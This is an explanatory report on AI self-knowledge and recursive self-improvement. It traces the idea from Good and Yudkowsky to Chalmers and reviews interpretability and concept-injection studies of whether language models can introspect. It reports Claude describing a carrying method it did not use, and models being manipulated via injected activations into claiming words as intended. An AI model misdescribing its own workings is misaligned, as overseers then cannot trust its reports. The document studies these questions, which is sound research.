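# Would an AI system understand its own design well enough to improve it?

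## The question and where the assumption of self-knowledge came from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI, and each improved system is better at making the next improvement. The idea is nearly as old as the computer, and many forecasts of very fast AI progress rest on it. Those forecasts often include a second assumption, not always stated, that a machine would know its own workings better than an outsider could and would improve faster because of it. The reasoning is that a program can read its own code, while a person cannot inspect their own neurons.

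The assumption that an AI system would understand its own design was natural when AI meant a program that people had written line by line. It is much less obvious for today's language models, because most of what determines their output was learned in training rather than written by people.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Ordinary software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Chat replies, computer code and an AI agent's commands are all produced this way. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, which is about a million tokens for several current models.

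A neural network makes the prediction. It is a long chain of multiplications and additions with some simple non-linear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they determine what the model does. A large model can have a trillion or more. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. Training starts from random weights, runs the model on a stretch of text, measures how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and nudges every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. After trillions of tokens the predictions are good. Developers then train the model further on answers that people or automatic checks have rated.

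While the network processes an input, it computes many temporary values, called activations, which differ from one input to the next. The weights stay the same until somebody trains the model again.

### Four layers of design

An AI system's design has at least four layers. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts self-improvement into levels of hardware, learning, code and goals. For a language model, it helps to divide the design by what an engineer can inspect and change.

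| Layer | Who wrote it | Form | Can a deployed model see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody; the training process set them | Files of numbers | No; the model computes with them but does not receive them as input |
| Training recipe | The developer's researchers, increasingly with AI | Data, objectives, settings and code | No, apart from what the developer has published |
| Infrastructure that trains and serves the model | The developer's engineers, increasingly with AI | Ordinary code, in very large amounts | Not in a customer's conversation; yes, if it works as an agent in the developer's codebase |
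| Scaffold | The developer or a customer | An ordinary program, plus instructions in plain language | The instructions, yes; the program, only if the agent can open its files |

The scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, making it an agent that can act over many steps. It is the smallest layer and the one most visible to the model.

When a language model explains how it was trained, it mostly draws on general knowledge of earlier models, unless its developer has added material about the new one. The model has usually read a good deal about how companies train language models, but the developer collected most of that text before the model existed.

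According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Claude doesn't necessarily know this code as an author would. A model keeps no memory of a past session unless a scaffold stores notes for it, and an earlier version of Claude may have written the file. In a new session, Claude has to read the code much as a new employee would.

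### Access, comprehension and the ability to improve

Talk of a machine that "knows its own design" conflates three things, though a machine can have one without having all three. Access means being able to get at the design, for instance by opening the file. Comprehension means knowing what the parts do, and why, well enough to predict the effects of a change. The ability to improve means being able to change the system so that it is better by some measure.

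A model could read all of its own weights without understanding how it works. Suppose it receives its trillion weights as text. A number such as −0.0173 takes about four tokens, so the weights would fill about four million context windows of a million tokens each. At one window a minute, a single copy of the model would need about seven and a half years to read them, while four million copies could finish in a minute. Each copy would have seen a quarter of a million numbers and learned nothing about how the model works, because no single number stands for a fact or a skill. A weight has its effect only when the network multiplies it by an activation, which depends on the input and on the weights in earlier parts of the network.

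An agent with the file on its disk could load the model, change some weights, run it and watch what happens, which would be more sensible than reading the file. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a network do, use roughly this method, and they do slowly gain understanding. But anyone who has the file can do the same, so the agent would not have privileged access, which is a way of knowing about oneself that an outsider with the same evidence and effort does not have. Opening one's own source code is not privileged access either, since another program can open the same file.

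Understanding a system doesn't guarantee the ability to improve it. An engineer can know exactly why a system is slow and still have no better design. People can also improve things without understanding how they work. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was.

Even a program that can improve code and has complete access to its own may not improve itself much. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) gives the example of running an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, on its own source code. The first pass might gain 20%, the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is no further gain.

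### Where the assumption came from

The usual starting point is the statistician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", which could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

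This argument does not assume self-knowledge. The machine succeeds because it is better at engineering than people are, and it could design something quite unlike itself. Good mentions self-improvement only in an aside about a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to build its successor for fear of losing its job. He replies that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, "by acquiring new equipment".

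Good also expected the builders of the first ultraintelligent machine to understand it only partly. It would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", whose behaviour Good's own theory of the brain would only partly explain. People would find the right parameters by successive approximation, using a mix of speculation, theory and experiment, and would then teach the machine much as they teach a child. They might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because the network would largely handle meaning by itself.

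A year later the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky did include self-knowledge. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Minsky expected rapid change as the machine improves "both itself and its model of itself". He described the two improving together and did not require a good self-model at the start.

The assumption took its strongest form in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The default scenario in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is that a single "seed AI", designed for self-improvement, becomes superintelligent. One table contrasts two sets of assumptions. In the reassuring set, the AI consists of "self-opaque neural nets" and lacks the skill to rewrite its own goals. The the other set assumes that the AI understands its own goal system and can change it at will. Yudkowsky recommended this second set as the "conservative" one,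 much as a bridge engineer plans for heavier lorries than anyone expects. The assumption therefore began partly as a safety margin, but it also reflected Yudkowsky's view that a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome.

Yudkowsky (2002) gave a longer treatment in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which appeared in print in 2007. He defined a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He argued that people perceive only the top levels of their own minds, such as their thoughts but not individual neurons, and that an AI could have better support for looking inward. It could also have something like a sense organ for code, which would make it "native to the world of programming" as no human is.

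Yudkowsky did not treat this understanding as all or nothing, and set out four stages of it:

- The AI can rewrite code without touching the algorithm, as an optimizing compiler does.
- It grasps simple design purposes. It can see, for example, what two different ways of storing the same list have in common.
- It can connect a measure of usefulness, such as how fast it retrieves a concept, to the particular algorithm responsible.
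- It can follow an unbroken line from what intelligence is, through its own thinking, down to source code and stored data.

Yudkowsky added that even the last of these stages does not ensure improvement, since an AI's inventions may be worse than what its programmers already had. In a passage that later retellings tend to omit, he wrote that a young AI would have to start on small parts of itself, and that its programmers would supply clear measures of performance. He expected it to have the same trouble understanding itself that a weak intelligence has with any complex system. Read literally, this means that a young AI has no privileged access to its own workings. In a 2006 mailing-list reply, Yudkowsky wrote that many of the opinions in the 2002 text had since changed.

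The simpler version circulated afterwards. The wiki entry *Seed AI*, by prhodes, Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues, lists understanding its own source code, including the code's purpose, syntax and architecture, among the defining abilities of a seed AI.

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument without any of this in *The Singularity* (2010). He asks whether the method that produces the first human-level AI is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but improving the process does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software is not obviously extendible either, because past a certain point a more exact copy is no smarter. Machine learning does look extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Both changes are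 to the training method, so nobody has to understand the weights that the old method produced.

People could take that first step themselves. For the later ones, where each AI builds the next, Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In the formal version, G(x) measures some capacity of a system x, say its programming ability, and G′(x) is the highest G among the systems that x is able to create. The process needs a start, G′(x) > G(x). It also needs design capacity to keep pace, so that for any two systems a and b in the line of descent, where a is the more capable,

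G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

This condition does not include self-knowledge, which could matter only if it raised G′ by making a system a better designer than its general ability would suggest.

Chalmers regards the thesis as the most promising place to attack. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or might not correlate with design skill. Returns might also diminish. If the first generation gains 10% and each later generation gains half as much as the one before, the series levels off about 21% above its starting point. Hall (2007) recounts in *Self-improving AI* that critics had come to call indefinite self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", and that attempts to build such a system had failed for half a century.

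### From programs people write to models they train

The seed AI was source code. Its programmers would have designed every part for a reason, and an AI that read the code could hope to recover those reasons. The code that defines a language model's network is shorter than most commercial software, and a competent programmer, human or AI, can follow it. But it contains almost nothing of what the model knows or how it solves problems. Training puts that in the weights, which no programmer wrote and which have no comments or named parts. A language model's source code is therefore easier to understand than a seed AI's would have been, but a model would learn much less about itself by reading it. On this point, Good's idea of neural circuitry that could be only partly explained fits language models better than the seed AI does.

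Training has also made it less clear what "self" means in self-improvement. Yampolskiy asks what the word refers to once a system has replaced most of its own code, and suggests that such a system is trying to build a different one that serves the same goals better. This is almost literally true of language models. When Claude improves Anthropic's training code, the model that benefits is a later one with new weights. Knowing how models of this kind respond to training helps with that work, and a rival company's researchers may know this as well as Claude does.

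The old assumption might still hold for the layers that do consist of code, since AI systems are now strong programmers. But like human engineers, they have to work out what existing code does, and why, before they can change it safely.

### Three possible answers

An AI may have the self-knowledge it needs, and not only because it can read files. A model's reports about itself come from the same network whose states they describe, so they could in principle depend on those states and not only on general knowledge. Reports that depend on those states are introspection in the strict sense. The test is whether a model describes or predicts itself better than a different model does from the same evidence. If it does not, its account of itself is no better than an outsider's, even if it is fluent.

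Another possibility is that an AI needs to understand its own design and doesn't. Large systems have many parts that depend on one another in undocumented ways, so someone who changes one part can unknowingly break another. If understanding is the bottleneck, AI systems should do well on small, self-contained changes but stall or cause damage when a change affects the whole system. Even an AI that programs well would have this problem, as a strong human programmer does on the first day of a new job.

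The remaining possibility is that an AI can do without self-knowledge, because it can test each change and keep the ones that work. The novelist Stanisław Lem had an early version of this idea in the 1960s. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* quotes him granting that we lack detailed knowledge of how a machine for amplifying intelligence would work inside, and adding, "We may not even need it." Training is the best evidence. It improves a trillion weights without anyone or anything understanding them, because a score fixed in advance shows which direction is better. Agents can apply the same approach to code. Anthropic describes a software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude had no inside knowledge of the system and little more to go on than some text and access to the machines. It tried one environment setting after another until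 it isolated the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, where the company would normally have expected two to three days of work.

Yudkowsky described one of the limits to this in the 2002 text. Evolution is testing without comprehension, and it handles a thousand separate small gains far more easily than two changes that help only in combination and do harm separately. The genetic code uses 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving one of the spare words a new meaning would make new proteins possible, but it would also ruin existing genes throughout the organism unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. A designer who understood the system could plan all of them together. An AI that proposes changes to code does not make them at random, as mutation does, so how much this limit matters depends on how much the AI understands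 before it starts testing.

Testing is also limited by its score, which only measures what somebody has thought to include, and some changes are too slow or too expensive to test many times. By Anthropic's own account, Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

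## How a language model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast, even though computers are built to do so. He reasoned that its thinking would happen many levels above the circuits that do its arithmetic, and that the upper level would not be able to control the lower one. Similarly, a person's neurons do a huge amount of processing every second, but the person can't directly use that processing to add up a grocery bill.

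Hofstadter made several such guesses. One that proved wrong was that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess. The computer scientist Davis points out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue disproved this. Davis adds that Deep Blue contained astonishingly little knowledge of chess. It chose superb moves, but it could not have answered whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one.

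The guess about addition has held up better. The chips that run a language model perform trillions of additions a second, but the model cannot use them directly to work out 36 + 59. Unless it writes code for a computer to run, it has to get the sum from its weights, as it gets the capital of Texas. The task is simple enough that researchers can compare the model's own account of its method with what happens inside it.

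### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper describes the model's workings in terms of features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that tends to appear when the text involves one particular thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

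For 36 + 59, researchers found two parallel paths in the model. One estimates the sum. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other finds the exact last digit. The model has in effect memorized the table of one-digit sums, and the entry for 6 and 9 activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The two results combine to favour 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to pick out the right one, and 92 is three away from 95.

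Neither path carries a one. In the method children learn at school, the carry turns the tens digit from 8 into 9, but here the rough estimate determines that digit.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The researchers had also traced how the model produced 95 in this chat version of the question and found the same features active, so the model was not using the carrying method in conversation either.

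Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's descriptions of carrying in its training text, and it learned to add because training favoured weights that produced the right digits, whatever the method. Ordinary training does not check whether the model's explanation matches the method it uses.

The model's reply justifies its answer but misdescribes how it got there. "How did you get that?" is often a request for a justification, and column addition does justify 95. A mathematician who sees an answer at once and then writes out a proof is not lying. But for improving the model, what matters is an accurate description of the process. A developer who believed the reply and wanted the model to make fewer mistakes in the tens digit would look for a faulty carry, when a poor estimate is the more likely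 cause.

The model may have had access to information about how it did the addition. While a language model writes later words, its attention layers can draw on activations from earlier in the conversation, including those from the addition. But the model's explanation shows no sign that it used them.

### How the researchers traced the paths

Individual neurons in a network are hard to interpret because most have several unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the first, using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. They inferred what each feature represents from the inputs that activate it. For arithmetic, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. A feature for "the second number ends in 9" would appear as evenly spaced stripes.

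For a single prompt, they then calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the final answer. After removing weak connections and grouping similar features by hand, they have an attribution graph, a kind of wiring diagram for one answer.

The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. The researchers test it by changing features in the real model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In one test, the text didn't look like arithmetic. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a list of scientific references, at an article from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting 36 volumes on from 1959 gives 1995, the year the model was about to predict. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This shows that the feature supplies the last digit,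 and that the model also uses it in text that isn't a written sum.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The cases they published are successes, and even in those they see only a small fraction of the mechanism. The imitation does not match the original model exactly, and the mismatch appears in the graph as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given which earlier words the attention layers draw on, so it cannot explain why they draw on those words.

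The absence of carrying from the graph is therefore weaker evidence than the two paths the researchers found, because the model could be doing some carrying in the part of the computation that the graph leaves out. Even then, the model's account would be poor, because it omits the estimate.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does roughly track whether it knows an answer. In a chat, features for "can't answer" are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, but an invented name doesn't, so the model replies that it doesn't know. Familiarity with a name is an imperfect guide, though. In one case the model seems to have made up a paper by a real researcher because it recognized the name but didn't know of a paper to go with it. Even this self-knowledge may be a plausible guess about what the model is likely to know.

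### People's explanations of their own choices

People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but none gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that position had influenced them, nearly all denied it.

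Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with common theories about what causes such choices. For example, someone who believes that good stockings have a fine knit may conclude that they chose a pair for its knit. Nisbett and Wilson also compared participants in experiments with outsiders who had only a description of the situation, and the two groups gave much the same explanations. In this report's terms, the participants showed no privileged access to their reasons. Claude's account of carrying the one looks similar, except that Claude got its theory of addition from text that people wrote.

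Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, recounts how psychologists later found that people can even fail to notice when someone has switched the outcome of a choice they made. Ferrara also points out that psychologists cannot set a particular internal state in a person and then ask about it. Researchers who have a model's weights can do this with the model, and some use it to test whether the model notices a change made inside it. This also gives them true answers about what goes on inside the model, which they can use for training.

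### Training a model to explain itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this on small models with freely available weights. They used existing interpretability methods to answer three kinds of question about a "target" model, and trained "explainer" models to give the answers directly:

- What kind of text activates this feature?
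- What happens to the output if some activations come from a different input? For example, the target reads "Paris is the capital of" with activations taken from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what.
- Would the target's answer to a multiple-choice question change without the hint in the prompt?

One explainer started as a copy of the target, and others as different models. If a model has privileged access to its own workings, the copy should explain the target better than the others after the same training.

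The researchers asked about a feature by inserting its activation pattern into the explainer's input in place of a word. The explainer received a prompt such as "At layer 12, [pattern] encodes" and completed the sentence. To score descriptions of features held back from training, the researchers had another model compare each description with an existing label. For whole activations, which mix many features, another model used the description to predict where in a text the pattern would be strong. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual strength, times 100.

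The target in this test was Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights.

| Explainer | Held-out features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (itself), trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous release | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, a model from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
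| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (itself), untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training nearly doubled the target's score on its own held-out features. With 0.8% of the training data, it had already reached 71% of its final score, compared with 35% for Qwen. Some of the remaining errors came from the existing labels, which are often poor. For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than". Its official label mentions computational processes, while the trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

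The evidence for privileged access is much less clear. The target explained itself better than Qwen explained it, but the previous Llama release did about as well as the target. The two Llamas have very similar activations on the same inputs. Qwen's have almost nothing in common with them, so Qwen first has to learn how to interpret the target's activations. The 70-billion-weight Llama had the same problem. Its score for whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers gave it a ready-made mapping between the two models' activations. Google's Gemma-2-9B scored 43 points when explaining itself, while the chat version of Gemma scored 57 when explaining Gemma-2-9B.

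In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2024), the study's first author, says that privileged access requires beating another model that has the same resources. Llama passes that test against Qwen but fails it against its own predecessor. Similar activations seem to help, and closely related models share them. An AI company keeps earlier versions of its models, so it could train last month's version to explain a new model's features.

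The target's lead was bigger on the other two questions, but Li and colleagues compared only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B on these, and no close relatives. When they swapped activations inside Qwen, Qwen predicted the exact result 64% of the time and Llama 54%. For the hints, the figures were 83% and 58%. When Llama was the target, its lead was smaller, about seven points on each question.

Without training, Qwen was very bad at both. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in under 9% of cases, but the answer changed in about two thirds of cases.

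A further check suggests that Qwen's lead on swapped activations reflects something closer to predicting its own behaviour than to reading its own internal state. Li and colleagues trained Qwen again without showing it the swapped-in activation. It still got 60% right, which is better than Llama did when shown the activation. Most of Qwen's success must have come from the text of the question and from knowing how it tends to respond to such text.

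In these experiments the target stayed fixed while the explainer's weights changed, so the trained copy was describing the model it used to be. Li lists this as an open problem, and it matters a good deal for a machine that keeps changing itself. Training a model to explain itself may change it enough that the explanations are no longer true, and someone then has to rerun the interpretability methods to get new ones.

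The explainers would not yet give a correct account of how a model adds 36 and 59. They described single features and the effects of single changes, but explaining the addition requires following several features in order. Li hopes that models will learn to combine these skills, but doubts that ordinary training will teach a model to identify its own circuits, the groups of parts that together do a job.

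### Studying the weights from outside

An AI system could also apply Lindsey and colleagues' approach to itself, by running interpretability tools on a copy of its own weights. It would have no initial advantage over its developers, to whom a model's learned strategies "arrive inscrutable", according to Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. But the work consists of forming hypotheses, writing code and running experiments, which AI agents already do in other fields.

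In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents explain circuits inside neural networks. They needed networks whose workings they already knew, so they used 84 small ones that other researchers had built from short programs and then retrained until the weights looked natural. One network calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One part marks each x, and another averages the marks.

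The agent gets examples of inputs and outputs and a list of the parts that matter. For each part, it observes the activations, proposes a role, and writes an experiment to test the proposal, for instance by switching the part off or replacing its activations. If the experiment refutes the proposal, the agent tries again. Finally, it sorts the parts into five types and describes what the whole network does.

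The researchers ran this procedure with four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at naming the type of part, getting 79% right. Always answering with the most common type would have scored 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at describing the whole task, getting 83% right, though the examples of inputs and outputs must help with that. Explaining in words what each part does was harder, and no model averaged above 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

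The stronger models usually started from sensible hypotheses. They more often went wrong when testing them, because their experimental plans were incomplete, their code crashed, or they left questions unresolved. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but only 52% of its code runs finished without an error, compared with 93% for Claude.

These networks are tiny, with an average of two parts to explain and never more than ten. Khan and colleagues therefore also tried a circuit that other researchers had found in 2025, which Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight of its ten parts correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Both worked out the main way the circuit moves the numbers to be added.

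So one AI model can now give a mostly correct account of how another one adds, at least once somebody has shown it where to look. But researchers had already published an analysis of this circuit, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may remember published findings about well-known circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) also reports that apparent agreement with human explanations can hide problems in how researchers evaluate the agent. The small networks are better evidence of real discovery, because the answers come from the programs the researchers started with.

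None of the four models was studying its own weights. If a model did, training it to describe its own features could quickly give it first guesses, which it would then have to test, as Li and colleagues say of all such descriptions. How much this would help depends on whether guessing or testing is the bottleneck. In the small networks the bottleneck was testing, where being the same model is no obvious advantage. Lindsey and colleagues expect guessing to be the bottleneck in large models, because their mechanisms will be hard to guess at all. Quick guesses would then help a lot, although a closely related model could probably supply them just as well.

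## Whether a model notices a change made inside it

Claude's report that it carried the one may not have depended at all on what happened inside it during the addition. Researchers can test whether a model's reports ever depend on its internal state by changing that state, keeping the text of the conversation the same, and checking whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on nine Claude models with a method called concept injection.

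### How concept injection works

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of activations to the next. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations in one layer just before the reply began. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread", which left a pattern specific to bread.

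The model then gets an unrelated prompt. It explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and does so on some trials but not others, and it asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, the researcher adds the bread pattern to its activations at each token:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations in the chosen layer, v is the pattern and α is the strength of the injection. The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so the model can't detect the injection by reading the text.

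A model could still learn of the change by reading its own reply. Injecting a strong enough pattern for "bread" makes a model write about bread, and after several odd sentences on the subject it may conclude that somebody has interfered. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

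Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the strongest of the nine models, succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. For Opus 4.1, the best conditions were an injection at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, with a strength of 2 or 4. The 100 trials without an injection produced no false alarms.

To check whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Yes answers did not increase. Random patterns had much less effect than concepts. Even when they were as large as a concept injected at strength 8, the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

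The results depended heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies looked like introspection.

In another experiment, Lindsey tested Claude without asking it to look inward. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of the conversation and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activations before that word, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for saying it. So Claude uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something, and anyone who can change those activations can mislead it.

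Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable and says that models usually fail. The mechanism behind them could be shallow and narrowly specialized, and such injections don't occur in ordinary use. Models may also invent many of the details in their replies. After researchers injected the pattern for text in capital letters, Claude correctly reported a thought about loudness or shouting, but it also called the thought "overly intense", which the experiment could not check.

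### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Only Anthropic can inject patterns into Claude, so other researchers repeated the experiment on models with freely available weights. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its intelligible replies and Llama in 32%, with no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

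When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. If the model had some grasp of what was injected, its wrong guesses should have been related to it, but they weren't. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect only that something is unusual. On this view, a model that names the right concept does so because the injection also makes it more likely to mention that concept.

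The timing fits this explanation. For injections at one layer, wrong guesses such as "apple" appeared about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones about 43 words in. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen still detected it about as often, but mentioned the concept much less for injections in the later layers.

Part of the apparent detection came from a bias towards answering yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself. Even at one of the better layers, injections led it to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias does not explain all of the apparent detection.

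Some evidence also suggests that naming an injected concept can be more than a side effect of the injection. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested six models that accept images as well as text. With a plain grey image and the same injection each time, Google's Gemma-3-27B detected and named the concept in 31% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but gave it in only 3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. If the injection merely pushed Gemma to say the word, the second question should have produced it at least as often.

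No other model in the study showed this advantage, and Gemma's was fragile. The model's success rate fell to about 3% when the image showed an unrelated object. Stronger injections often led it to report the injected concept as something in the picture.

### Unusual activations or an unusual prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, "somebody changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in the same trials. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which only the second is true. They left the activations alone and began the prompt with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X", then asked the usual question about injected thoughts.

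Singh and colleagues report that four open-weight models often mistook manipulated prompts for injections. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B made this mistake even though both had reproduced Lindsey's pattern with very few false alarms on ordinary trials. The mistake might be understandable if the only other answer was that nothing had happened, so the researchers also ran a version with a third answer, that somebody had manipulated the prompt. Llama then scored near chance and leaned towards "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that these models are incapable of introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to tell the two cases apart.

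Singh and colleagues also re-examined a 2025 test by Li Ji-An and colleagues. In this test, researchers sort sentences into two groups by the activations they produce in a model, show the model some sentences with their group labels, and ask it to label new ones. In one version, a simple classifier given only the words, before the network had processed them, did as well as the model, so success there need not reflect knowledge of one's own activations. In another, the groups matched whether a sentence described something unethical. When Singh's team broke that link, the model's accuracy fell to roughly what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

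### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection has to establish two things. The first is privileged access, which here means that the model could not produce its report from the input alone. The sentence-labelling test fails this condition, but concept injection meets it by design because the text never changes.

The second condition is second-order computation, which means the model has to form a representation *about* its internal state, such as "my normal processing was altered", and base its report on that representation. Using the state is not enough, because a model also uses its activations to judge that a film review is positive, and that isn't considered introspection.

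A system could pass the injection test without any second-order computation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but the rule would not represent anything about that state. This matters in practice because the rule would miss any change that didn't push the activations past that size.

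Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness includes a similar requirement, and Lindsey says the experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet it. Accurate answers aren't enough to show that a model meets it, because a model following a crude rule could give the same answers as one that really monitors itself. Researchers have therefore looked at how models produce their answers.

### What happens inside the model

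In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey (2026), traced how Gemma-3-27B detects injections. Some features in its later layers, called gates, promote the answer "no" by default. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, each respond weakly to a particular kind of disturbance. An injection activates some of these carriers, which together suppress the gates so the model can answer "yes".

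The researchers tested this by changing the gates. When they set the gates in injection trials back to their normal values, detection fell from about 40% to 10%. When they copied the gates' values from injection trials into ordinary ones, the model falsely reported an injection in up to 25% of trials.

The model's detection of injected concepts involves more than a push towards answering "yes". Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts, A and B, and injected the difference between their patterns both as A − B and as B − A. These are exact opposites, so a single "yes" direction could respond to only one of them. The model detected both in 23% of pairs.

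Models gain the ability to notice injections when developers train them on pairs of better and worse answers. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. Other parts of training seem to hide the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the activation pattern behind refusals, detection rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. Models can therefore probably detect more than the 20% of injections that Lindsey found.

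Macar and colleagues found that naming the concept relies mostly on separate parts of the network, much as Lederman and Mahowald had inferred. The mechanism Macar and colleagues describe is an anomaly detector, as Singh and colleagues had suspected.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. They count a report as introspection if it depends on the internal change, the model reaches it by an internal route, and it does more than put the injected concept into words. They asked three smaller models which of ten tokens had received an injection. The models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing. One group of attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, influenced whether a model reported a change, and another influenced which token it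 named. When the researchers redirected the second group to a different token, the models most often named that token. These reports clearly depend on internal state, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how much a report must involve to count as introspection.

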